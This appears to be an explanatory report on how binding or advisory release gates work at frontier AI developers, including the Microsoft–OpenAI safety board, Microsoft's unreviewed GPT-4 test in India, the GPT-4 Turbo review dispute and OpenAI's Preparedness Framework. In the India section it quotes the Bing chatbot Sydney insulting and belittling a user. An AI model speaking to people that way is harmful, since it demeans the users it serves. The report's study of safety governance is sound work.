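# Binding release gates and advisory safety review at frontier AI developers

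## What makes a release gate binding

A release gate is a check that an AI model must pass before its developer makes it available to users. Companies that build the most capable models test them for dangerous abilities before launch, and many have a committee, an officer or a board judge the results. Some of these reviewers can stop a launch, while others can only send a recommendation to a chief executive, who is free to reject it.

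*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) defines a frontier developer as any organisation that builds frontier models, which are highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the standard examples.

### From training to launch

During training, engineers test a model at several checkpoints, and they are often the same people who are building it. Before launch, a separate team may test it again with prompts the builders have not seen. Some companies also commission tests from outsiders, such as the research organisation METR, or hire "red teams" to attack the model's safeguards. The developer then adjusts those safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring of use), and somebody decides whether to launch. OpenAI spent six months on this kind of work before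 it released GPT-4 in 2023. Time is usually short. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days.

Launch is a natural point for a check because much of what follows is hard to undo. Users find ways around safeguards, and a developer cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) after publishing them.

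Most of the rules for this stage are in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these policies against 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In their account, a complete framework covers how the company identifies risks, how much risk it will accept, what safeguards it will use and who is responsible for what. Its central rule is that if a model reaches a capability threshold, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, specified safeguards must be working, and the developer should pause if it cannot get them working.

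Developers can and do rewrite these policies. Anthropic's original framework contained a pause commitment of this kind. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the company dropped it in February 2026, kept its existing safeguards, and added regular public risk reports and a list of goals it calls non-binding.

The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%. They did better on one point that matters here: ten of the twelve earned at least half marks for describing how the company makes go/no-go decisions. Yet Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who holds the final decision or a veto. A company can set out a decision procedure in some detail and still leave open whether anyone in it can refuse. (The scores measure published text. Practice inside a company may be better or worse.)

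### Six elements of a gate

Whether a refusal holds depends on six features of the gate, and a weakness in any one of them can undo the others.

A review needs a trigger, such as a date, an amount of computing power, a test result or a request from the product team. Naver, a South Korean developer, commits to evaluating its models every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. A trigger is weak if the executive sponsoring the launch can decide that no review is due. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) warns that a company may also define its triggers so narrowly that the power to stop a release never applies. A company can also leave its reviewers out altogether. Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. *How to design an AI ethics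 board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) counts the case among several failures of such boards.

Whether a gate is binding also depends on the standard that reviewers apply. Some developers assess residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards. Others assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose, so a competitor's carelessness can make a model acceptable. Vague wording is a problem under either standard. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on stating an acceptable level of risk that outsiders could verify, and many relied on words like "severe". Pre-committed criteria, which a developer fixes before it knows the test results, leave less room for argument. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare them to the registration of medical trials, where researchers write down beforehand what would count as success.

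The decision right, the formal authority to approve or refuse a release, may belong to one executive, two executives acting jointly, a committee, the board of directors or an outsider. If a committee holds it, procedure matters a good deal, including how many members must attend, whether a majority is counted from all members or only those present, and who can call a meeting. A committee that can meet only at the company's request may not meet in an emergency.

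A release gate also needs a default for when nobody decides. If a model may launch only with approval, indecision blocks the release, whereas if it may launch unless someone objects, indecision allows it. Schuett and colleagues point out that a high quorum or a large required majority can bias a board towards inaction. Such voting rules would therefore make the gate stricter under the first default and looser under the second.

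An override is a decision to launch despite a safety body's refusal or objection, or without its review. Few organisations would accept a refusal that nobody could reverse, so the practical choice is who may reverse it and on what terms. Schuett and colleagues suggest, for example, that a company's directors might overrule an ethics board only with the same voting majority that the ethics board had reached. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording the name of anyone who overrides a warning.

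The last element is the consequence of skipping the gate, which may be nothing, an internal investigation, a contractual penalty or a fine. If the sponsor faces no consequence, the rest of the design depends on goodwill. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework. Gomez and colleagues give launches made without the required safety sign-off as an example of what should trigger an unscheduled audit.

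| Element | Towards the advisory end | Towards the binding end |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The sponsor asks for a review | A date or test result starts it automatically |
| Standard | General words, open to argument after the test | Measurable criteria fixed before the test |
| Decision right | The sponsor decides after hearing advice | Someone other than the sponsor must approve |
| No decision | The launch goes ahead | The launch waits |
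| Override | The sponsor may overrule, without giving reasons | Only a separate body may overrule, on the record |
| Skipping the gate | No consequence | A penalty large enough to matter |

### Advice, vetoes and actual influence

An advisory review ends in a recommendation that the decision-maker may reject. A release gate is binding if the reviewers' refusal stops the launch unless someone other than the launch's sponsor lawfully reverses their decision. A gate can therefore be binding even if the board of directors can overturn that decision. If the chief executive is pressing for the launch and can also overrule the reviewers, the gate is advisory, whatever the company calls it.

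Real arrangements fall between these two poles. A company might require its chief executive to answer a recommendation in writing, which is slightly stronger than advice alone. A safety officer's veto is weaker if the chief executive can dismiss the officer. Even binding power has limits. Schuett and colleagues consider it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal ethics board's decisions legally binding, since the company controls the board and can disband it. An external board can bind the company by contract, but it cannot physically prevent a launch, and the company faces at most liability for breach. In 2023, the only ethics board Schuett and colleagues knew of with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram and has no say over AI releases.

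*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper about military uses of AI, argues that ethics reviews produce plenty of knowledge about risk, but that this knowledge does not prevent harm without the authority to refuse. The paper expresses this as an inequality in which the probability of harmful use is far lower with a protected veto than without one. But the inequality treats a veto as either present or absent, and a veto's effect depends heavily on whether its holder dares to use it.

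The number of bad launches a body stops is the number it reviews, multiplied by the share it objects to and the share of those objections that stand. An advisory group can therefore stop more bad launches than a body with a veto. Suppose each reviews the same ten launches that should not happen. An advisory group that management trusts objects to eight, and the chief executive accepts its advice every time, so all eight are stopped. A veto holder who fears dismissal refuses only three, and all three refusals stand.

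Advisers can also put pressure on a company by publishing their objections or resigning. Employees may threaten to leave with them, which hurts a company that depends on scarce talent. But formal powers can go unused. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years but never used its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023.

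Formal power still matters. A perfect record of accepted advice may mean that management listens, or that the advisers have learned which objections to keep to themselves, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. Advisory influence also depends on the temperament of one chief executive and can vanish when a launch is most valuable. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". However, they do not want companies to compete on the number of stops, and they consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative.

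### A failed test two weeks before launch

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A developer plans to launch a model on the 15th of the month. Its framework requires safeguards that block at least 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a dangerous pathogen. On the 1st, testers get through in six of every 100 attempts. Engineers say a repair will take six weeks. The chief executive is sponsoring the launch, and customers have signed contracts that start on the 15th.

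Under advisory review, the safety group might recommend a delay. The chief executive could read the report, note that a competitor's model already gives similar help, and launch anyway without breaking any rule. The launch would go ahead even if the chief executive never replied, because no rule requires a reply first.

Suppose the chief executive and a safety officer must both sign before a model is released. If the officer refuses, the chief executive can ask for a retest with easier prompts, or dismiss the officer and appoint someone who will sign. The model can then be released without breaking the rule. Requiring two signatures also means that each signatory may assume the other has read the test report closely. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, advises against splitting responsibility for risk between executives because doing so tends to dilute it.

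A board veto is in principle the strongest internal arrangement, because the directors can replace the chief executive. But they must first learn of the failure, and most of them work part-time and rely on papers that the executives write, where a line such as "mitigation in progress" may not alarm anyone. The veto can also come too late if the rule only lets the board object. If the launch is two weeks away and the next board meeting is in five, the model can launch three weeks before the directors meet, whereas a rule requiring their approval would hold it back.

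How binding an outside veto is depends on where the outsider's power comes from. If an independent body refuses approval under a contract with a $20 million penalty, and the launch is worth $200 million, the developer may simply pay. Defying a government order means breaking the law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records. The department used an export-control directive and cited national security. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper published two months before the order, states that no institution can compel a frontier developer to change, delay or withdraw a deployment. The order shows that an outside stop is possible, but it falls short of a release gate because it came after launch, under a law written for other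 purposes.

### Designing the people who say no

In the invented case, the outcome often depended on who could dismiss the safety officer and who wrote the board's papers, neither of which is part of the gate itself. Research on internal oversight deals mostly with such questions, and much of it draws on banking and auditing.

The most common template is the "three lines" model. The first line is the managers who build the product and are responsible for its risks. The second, typically risk and compliance staff, supports and challenges those managers. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board rather than to management. Schuett argues that frontier developers need this third line because a pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. Auditors could sit in on meetings, interview staff and tell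 the directors how far to trust what the executives report. A chief risk officer would still report to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee, so the directors would hear from both the risk officer and the auditors.

Auditing makes existing vetoes harder to evade, but it doesn't add a new one, because auditors do not normally approve launches. Gomez and colleagues list release gates, escalation and override controls among the things to audit, and they recommend keeping auditors' incentives separate from model launches. They also point to a limit, citing the credit agency Equifax. It had risk registers and written incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but attackers still got in through a known flaw that nobody had patched.

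Schuett and colleagues propose that an ethics board choose its own later members, since a company that picks them can influence the board over time. They would require a special majority and a stated reason, such as misconduct, to remove a member, and would not allow removal over how a member decided a case. Poor initial appointments can bring down the whole board. Google closed an advisory council in 2019, one week after announcing it, amid protests over its members.

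A company that funds its reviewers directly can also use the money as leverage. Meta pays for its Oversight Board through a trust that it funds several years ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and propose that all participating developers pay into a shared fund for supervisors with the power to halt a release. They judge a supervisor's independence by who can fire the supervisor and who pays their pension. They add that one kind of independence is not enough, and cite NASA's practice of giving safety-critical software to a separate team with its own managers and budget.

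There is little evidence on how well the three lines model or internal audit works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said that their organisation followed the three lines model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics say that second-line staff are too close to the people making the profits, and that splitting responsibility among several parties leaves nobody really in charge. Internal audit on its own has somewhat better support. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions. Schuett also concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence their auditors.

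Frontier developers have so far adopted little of this, at least in their published policies. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks zero for internal audit and eight zero for having an executive risk officer. A hypothetical company that copied the best governance provision from each of its peers would score 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap exists mainly because developers haven't adopted known practices, since banks and airlines worked these out long ago.

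## The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board and the GPT-4 test in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. The companies had worked together since 2019. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft built the models into products such as its search engine, Bing. In 2022 Microsoft ran an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. When a former OpenAI employee made the claim public in 2024, Microsoft first denied it and then admitted it.

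Two other cases from the same period concern skipped or disputed reviews. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive and its chief technology officer disagreed over whether a new model had to go before the Deployment Safety Board. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published a model after missing a required test.

### How the joint board worked

Microsoft (2023), a paper the company prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit, gives the fullest public description of the board. Microsoft and OpenAI jointly defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to be reviewed before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment means using a model in another product, as Microsoft does when it builds an OpenAI model into Bing. As written, the requirement therefore covered launches by either company.

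For each review, staff at both companies prepared documents recording how they had identified and measured the model's risks and what they had done to reduce them. These could include results from red-team attacks and outside evaluations. The teams drew on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook for AI products, and on OpenAI's experience of building and releasing models. The review also covered "model capability discovery", or finding out what a new model can do. By October 2023 the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

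After a model passed the joint board's review, Microsoft's own reviewers separately assessed the finished product, where filters and other safeguards can change how the model behaves. For Bing's chatbot, these included content filters, links to source websites and a limit on conversation length. Difficult questions could go to Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, which the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, co-chaired.

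Microsoft gave much less detail about the board's power. In describing the DSB, it did not specify the thresholds themselves, the members, the voting rule or any penalty for launching without review. It also did not say whether a refusal would stop a launch or who could reverse that refusal. These gaps matter more for a joint board than for an internal one. A chief executive can discipline a department that ignores the company's safety committee, but OpenAI's chief executive had no such authority over the Bing team. A contract could have set a penalty, but Microsoft mentioned no such contract.

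There is some evidence that the Deployment Safety Board withheld approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes an episode from the winter of 2022. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The safety board may have refused the other two, or it may not have finished reviewing them.

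### One board or several

Reports differ on whether the board was OpenAI's alone or shared with Microsoft. In a New York Times article on OpenAI's critics, Roose (2024) described it as a joint effort between the two companies, which matches Microsoft's paper. Several accounts of the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI treat it as OpenAI's alone. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* called it "the company's" board, and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, called it internal.

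Microsoft's own statements are also slightly inconsistent. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the Times in 2024 that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. But in its 2023 paper, Microsoft dated the joint board's processes to 2021 and listed GPT-4 among the models reviewed. The companies may have begun with a looser process and formed the board itself later, which would make both statements roughly true, but neither statement confirms this.

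The evidence best fits a single joint board for OpenAI's frontier models, followed by a separate Microsoft product review. Microsoft's eventual admission about India concerned the joint board. The witness who described the 2023 dispute inside OpenAI may have meant either the joint board or a body that OpenAI ran by itself.

Which releases a refusal could have stopped depends on whose board it was. A joint board could in principle refuse a release by either company. Microsoft's product review could hold back Bing but not ChatGPT. A board that belonged only to OpenAI could hold back OpenAI's launches, but could stop Microsoft's only if a contract gave it that right. Both companies have since adopted their own safety frameworks, with different bodies and rules.

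### The test in India

Microsoft told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Microsoft staff called the chatbot Sydney. In 2022, the Bing team added an early version of GPT-4 to a trial in India.

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta posted a complaint on Microsoft's public support forum. The title was "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. The chatbot had told Gupta, "You are irrelevant and doomed." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called this "a futile and desperate attempt" (Fortune, 2023). Gupta had also sworn at the chatbot and threatened to expose it, which is unusual in a search session, but other people would soon treat the public version the same way.

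Another user wrote on the forum that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The company's customer service representative did not seem to know about the trial and asked whether the post was about Bing. A live trial can reveal problems only if users' complaints reach the people running it, and this complaint apparently went no further than the forum.

Digital Trends reported that the trial had covered Indonesia as well as India, at some time between November and January. Microsoft announced the new Bing in February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of users. Within days, people in the United States were publishing similar hostile and bizarre replies from Bing, and Microsoft limited conversations to five turns.

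Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had been "running in several markets for a year with no one complaining". Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic, then found Gupta's post, and Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Scott, the co-chair of the Responsible AI Council, had meanwhile defended the public preview, saying that such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Microsoft had already tested Sydney outside the lab, and Gupta had described the behaviour on Microsoft's website about eleven weeks before the launch.

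At this point the public did not know which model was behind the new Bing. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been using it for about six weeks (Peters, *The Bing AI bot has been secretly running GPT-4*, The Verge). Three months later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting the unreleased model into its search engine (summarised in *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, Business Standard). That report concerned the general launch of the Bing chatbot.

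In its paper for the UK summit that October, Microsoft presented Bing's chatbot as an example of careful release. It described extensive internal red-teaming before the limited preview and a gradual expansion afterward, but left out the Indian trial.

### Microsoft's denial and reversal

The claim that Microsoft had bypassed the board became public in June 2024, when nine current and former OpenAI employees were campaigning for stronger whistleblower protections. One of the organisers was Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. He told Roose that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the DSB, rarely seemed to slow anything down, and gave the test in India as an example.

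According to Kokotajlo, some OpenAI employees believed that the version of Bing under test in India contained GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft never got the board's approval for the test. He said the board then learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely.

Shaw at first denied this. The article as the NZ Herald first carried it includes his original reply that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that the first release of GPT-4 technology, in early 2023, had gone through review. While the denial stood, it weakened the whole campaign. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the Indian test as Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and noted that Microsoft said it had not happened.

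Microsoft changed its answer after the Times published the article. Shaw said that the company had looked into the matter further and discovered "a small flight" (a trial on a limited share of users) on Bing, in which some results came from an early form of GPT-4. Shaw added that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, although they received approval later.

In his second statement, Shaw conceded most of the important facts: Microsoft had run GPT-4 on live users without prior review by the safety board. He did not say how many people took part, who at Microsoft had authorised the test or when the later approval came. The first denial may well have been an honest mistake. If so, Microsoft's press office could not easily find out which models the company had run on its own users less than two years earlier, and an outside partner would have had even more trouble doing so.

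In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drawing on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. They reported that Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, was leaving a board meeting when an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Zvi quoted the passage in *OpenAI #16*, including a remark by Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher: "It just was kind of completely ignored."

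Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) added, from the same investigation, that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. If so, Microsoft knowingly overrode that advice. Shaw's statement is consistent with this account, but also with the Bing team never having thought to ask. Madhyamam also wrote, incorrectly, that Microsoft confirmed the test only after the New Yorker published its investigation. Shaw had confirmed it about two years earlier, in 2024.

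Rosie Campbell gave the most recent account on 7 May 2026, as a witness in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024, after it disbanded her team, which worked on preparing for highly capable AI. She testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it.

These people were in very different positions to know what had happened.

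| Person | Role | Direct knowledge | Relied on others for, or could not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepa Gupta | Bing user | The chatbot's replies | Which model wrote them |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI researcher from 2022 | Attitudes to safety inside OpenAI | Whether Microsoft had approval |
| Frank Shaw | Microsoft spokesman | The company's official answer | What the Bing team had done |
| Jacob Hilton | OpenAI researcher | OpenAI's muted reaction | Decisions at Microsoft |
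| Tasha McCauley | OpenAI director | What Altman told the directors | The test itself |
| Rosie Campbell | OpenAI safety employee, 2021–2024 | How OpenAI's safety teams worked | Decisions at Microsoft |

Microsoft admitted the central fact against its own interest, after first denying it, so that fact does not depend on the former employees' accounts. Kokotajlo also had little to gain from inventing the story, since he had been prepared to give up about $1.7 million in equity rather than sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI.

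It is much less certain that Gupta was talking to GPT-4. Microsoft had been running older models in India since 2020, and the 2022 flight only "mixed in" results from the new one. Many retellings treat the forum complaint and the unapproved test as one event. Kokotajlo's claim that strange behaviour alerted the DSB makes the connection plausible, but nobody has published logs showing which model replied to Gupta.

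### A small risk and a bad precedent

Campbell told the court that the model tested in India posed no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". She wanted safety processes that people inside the company knew were "followed reliably".

A defender of Microsoft could point out that the worst known result of the trials in India was some rude messages. Releasing a product to a few users before many is a standard precaution, and Microsoft listed it among its safety measures for Bing. If every small trial needed a full review, teams might run fewer of them and discover problems later, after a wider release.

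But this judgment of the risk came afterwards. In 2022 GPT-4 was the most capable model OpenAI had built, and the DSB existed to find out what such a model could do before the public used it. A team that skips review for low-risk launches must already know which ones are low-risk. A sensible rule could still treat small trials more lightly, with a shorter review or a cap on the number of users, but the reviewers would have to set those terms before the trial began.

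David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, made much the same point as Campbell. He said that if something needs safety review, "it needs to happen", and called this a matter of process. Zvi argues that the test did lasting harm because the idea of Sydney entered the text that developers train later models on. That is possible, but most writing about Sydney followed the public release of February 2023, so the Indian trial can account for only a small part of that writing.

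The late review also favoured Microsoft, because the model was already running in Bing and would stay there as long as the DSB did nothing. To enforce its rule, the board would have had to demand that Microsoft withdraw a model people were already using. None of the accounts describes such a demand or any penalty for the Bing team.

An earlier review probably would not have prevented the trouble of February 2023. Kokotajlo said that the board knew of Bing's strange behaviour and let the wider release proceed. Shaw said that a safety body reviewed and approved that release. If both are right, the reviewers had at least some warning and still passed a product that went on to insult users in public. The release gate that Microsoft evaded in India may therefore have been too weak to help even when Microsoft did go through it.

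### The GPT-4 Turbo dispute

Reports of the trial often mention a second incident alongside the Indian test, and some confuse the two. The second incident involved a different model and took place inside OpenAI, and the review eventually went ahead.

The main witness was Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. The court watched a video of her sworn deposition on 6 May 2026, the day before Campbell testified. Peters (2026) reported it for The Verge in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No."

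Murati had checked at the time with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as general counsel and is now chief strategy officer. She found that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing", so she made sure the model went through the board, to be safe. Peters's report does not name the model, but The New Yorker identified it as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster successor to GPT-4, in November 2023.

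The Turbo review is easy to confuse with the Indian test because both involve a version of GPT-4, the same safety board and something Altman said or failed to say. A Windows Central article on Altman's dismissal, for example, describes the test in India and then adds that OpenAI's lead counsel "refuted the allegations", which may be a garbled reference to Kwon contradicting Altman over the Turbo review.

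Murati's evidence is stronger than most of the testimony about India because she spoke to both Altman and Kwon herself and gave her account under oath. But her reported testimony does not show that she heard what the two men had said to each other. Altman might have misunderstood an earlier conversation with the lawyers, or presented a vague remark as a decision. Murati judged that he had not told her the truth, but an outsider can be confident only that his account conflicted with Kwon's.

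Altman could have got the model released without review, and without overruling the board, as long as Murati believed that the rule did not apply. Claiming an exemption is an easy way to avoid a release gate, because the reviewers never meet and so cannot refuse. The claim could also have sounded reasonable in this case, since Turbo was an update of a model that had already passed review, and a lawyer could have argued in good faith that it crossed no new capability threshold.

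The review took place because Murati doubted what Altman told her and was senior enough to check with the general counsel. A junior manager would probably have accepted the chief executive's word that the lawyers had cleared a launch. OpenAI could have made the gate less dependent on one person by requiring the legal department to send any exemption directly to the board in writing, and by letting the board decide whether its own rules applied.

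Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related" and did not present the episode as a dispute about safety policy. She said she had wanted him to lead with clarity and not undermine her work. She also said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Yet when the directors dismissed him in November 2023, she wanted him to stay as chief executive and feared that the company would fall apart without him.

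### What OpenAI's directors knew

The DSB was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which oversaw the whole company and could dismiss the chief executive. The directors could in principle have acted when a partner bypassed the safety review, but they depended largely on Altman to tell them about it.

McCauley testified on the same day as Campbell. She said the directors' task was to oversee the business on behalf of the nonprofit that controlled it, and that their main way of doing so was "being called into question". They did not trust the information they received enough to make informed decisions. She also said that Altman had not told the directors about the decision to launch ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, another former director, recalled that the board "voiced extreme concern" over that release.

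Counting Altman's claim about the three GPT-4 enhancements, the directors lacked accurate information about a release or its review on three occasions. TechCrunch reported that the Indian test was one of the warning signs that led them to dismiss Altman in November 2023. In video testimony, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" that included resistance to the board's oversight. The directors reversed the dismissal within days, after most employees sided with Altman and Microsoft worked to bring him back. McCauley and Toner lost their board seats.

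It is unclear how much Altman knew about the test in India, or when he learned of it. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft did not disclose the test to OpenAI's leadership at the time. If so, Altman could not have warned the directors in advance, but he could have told them once he found out. McCauley's complaint is that he didn't. She heard about the test in passing from an employee, after a meeting where Altman had been available to answer questions.

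Altman rejected the general charge of dishonesty, telling the court on 12 May, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He said he disagreed with testimony that had portrayed him otherwise (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Associated Press). This broad answer does not explain the conflict with Kwon or the silence over India.

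OpenAI's responses were similarly general. In 2024 its spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems". At the trial, Campbell agreed under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers that the company's approach to safety was, in her "speculative opinion", better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. The comparison was a fair reply to Musk, but it is irrelevant to whether OpenAI and Microsoft followed their own procedure.

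Many of the witnesses had reasons to favour one side. Musk owned a competitor, and his lawyers called Campbell and paid Schizer. Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Murati now runs a company that competes with OpenAI, and McCauley had lost her seat in the dispute she was describing. Altman was defending his job. These interests don't make the testimony false, and on India it agrees with what Microsoft had already admitted.

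The trial did not test the safety claims directly. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years (Ars Technica, *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial*, 2026). He argued that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a profit-making company. He wanted Altman removed and OpenAI and Microsoft to pay $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm. Safety reviews came up as evidence that the company had drifted from its mission. On 18 May 2026 the jury ruled in OpenAI's favour (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, 2026). The verdict on Musk's claims did not establish that Microsoft had the DSB's approval or that Murati was mistaken.

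McCauley testified that it was "very suboptimal" for such decisions to come down to one chief executive when the public good was at stake, and she argued for stronger government regulation.

### WizardLM-2

In April 2024, two months before Kokotajlo's claims appeared, Microsoft had another lapse, this time with its own models. A group of its researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of language models with downloadable weights. They withdrew it almost at once and apologized publicly for accidentally missing a required step, toxicity testing, which measures how readily a model produces abusive or hateful text. They explained that they had not released a model for some months and were unfamiliar with the new release process.

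This failure was much simpler than the others. No executive disputed whether the test applied, and there is no sign that the team tried to avoid it. The requirement was clear enough that the researchers recognised their mistake within about a day. But the process allowed them to upload the files without a test result, so the gate worked only if the people publishing the model remembered it.

Microsoft did enforce the rule afterwards, which it apparently never did with the Bing trial in India. Enforcement came too late to accomplish much, because users had already downloaded the weights, and some put copies back online. With Bing, Microsoft could have switched off the early GPT-4 at any time, because it ran on Microsoft's own servers.

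A technical lock would have caught this mistake with little effort. Microsoft could have kept the research team out of the account that publishes its models until someone else had confirmed the test results. The same kind of lock might have helped in India if the Bing team had needed a key from the joint board to connect a new OpenAI model to live users. It would have helped less with GPT-4 Turbo, where the argument was over whether the model needed the board's approval at all.

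## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive's final say

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out the company's release procedure. Staff test a model for dangerous abilities, and an internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) judges the results and sends a recommendation to the chief executive, Sam Altman, who may reject it. OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023, a month after its directors dismissed and reinstated Altman, and the second on 15 April 2025.

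The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and a more severe one called Critical. A model above the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one above the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

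### From automated tests to a launch decision

The procedure applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also applies to major AI agents that only OpenAI's staff use, to important new features, and to small updates that are unexpectedly capable. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG decides.

That last rule addresses the weakness that the GPT-4 Turbo dispute exposed, when Mira Murati had to find out for herself whether the lawyers had exempted a model from review. But the rule applies only if someone first recognizes that the case is unclear. The framework also has no specific rule for a partner that gives its own users an unreleased OpenAI model, as Microsoft did in India.

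Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that is very good at biology. Staff begin with automated tests that cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with its strongest settings and the best available tools, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people may later find better ways to use it.

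Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High. Staff submit the scores to the SAG in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read them. The group can then conclude that the model has reached High, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which gathers evidence through slower and more expensive methods such as laboratory studies or tests by outside specialists.

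A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives meaningful help to a person with only basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. The SAG weighs all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are, so the pre-committed scores inform its finding but do not determine it. This flexibility can make the review stricter as well as looser. For example, OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule the possibility out.

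If the biology model has reached High, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the release could lead to severe harm, match each to specific safeguards, give evidence of how well those safeguards work, and estimate the remaining risk. They also decide how to measure each safeguard and set a pass mark for it.

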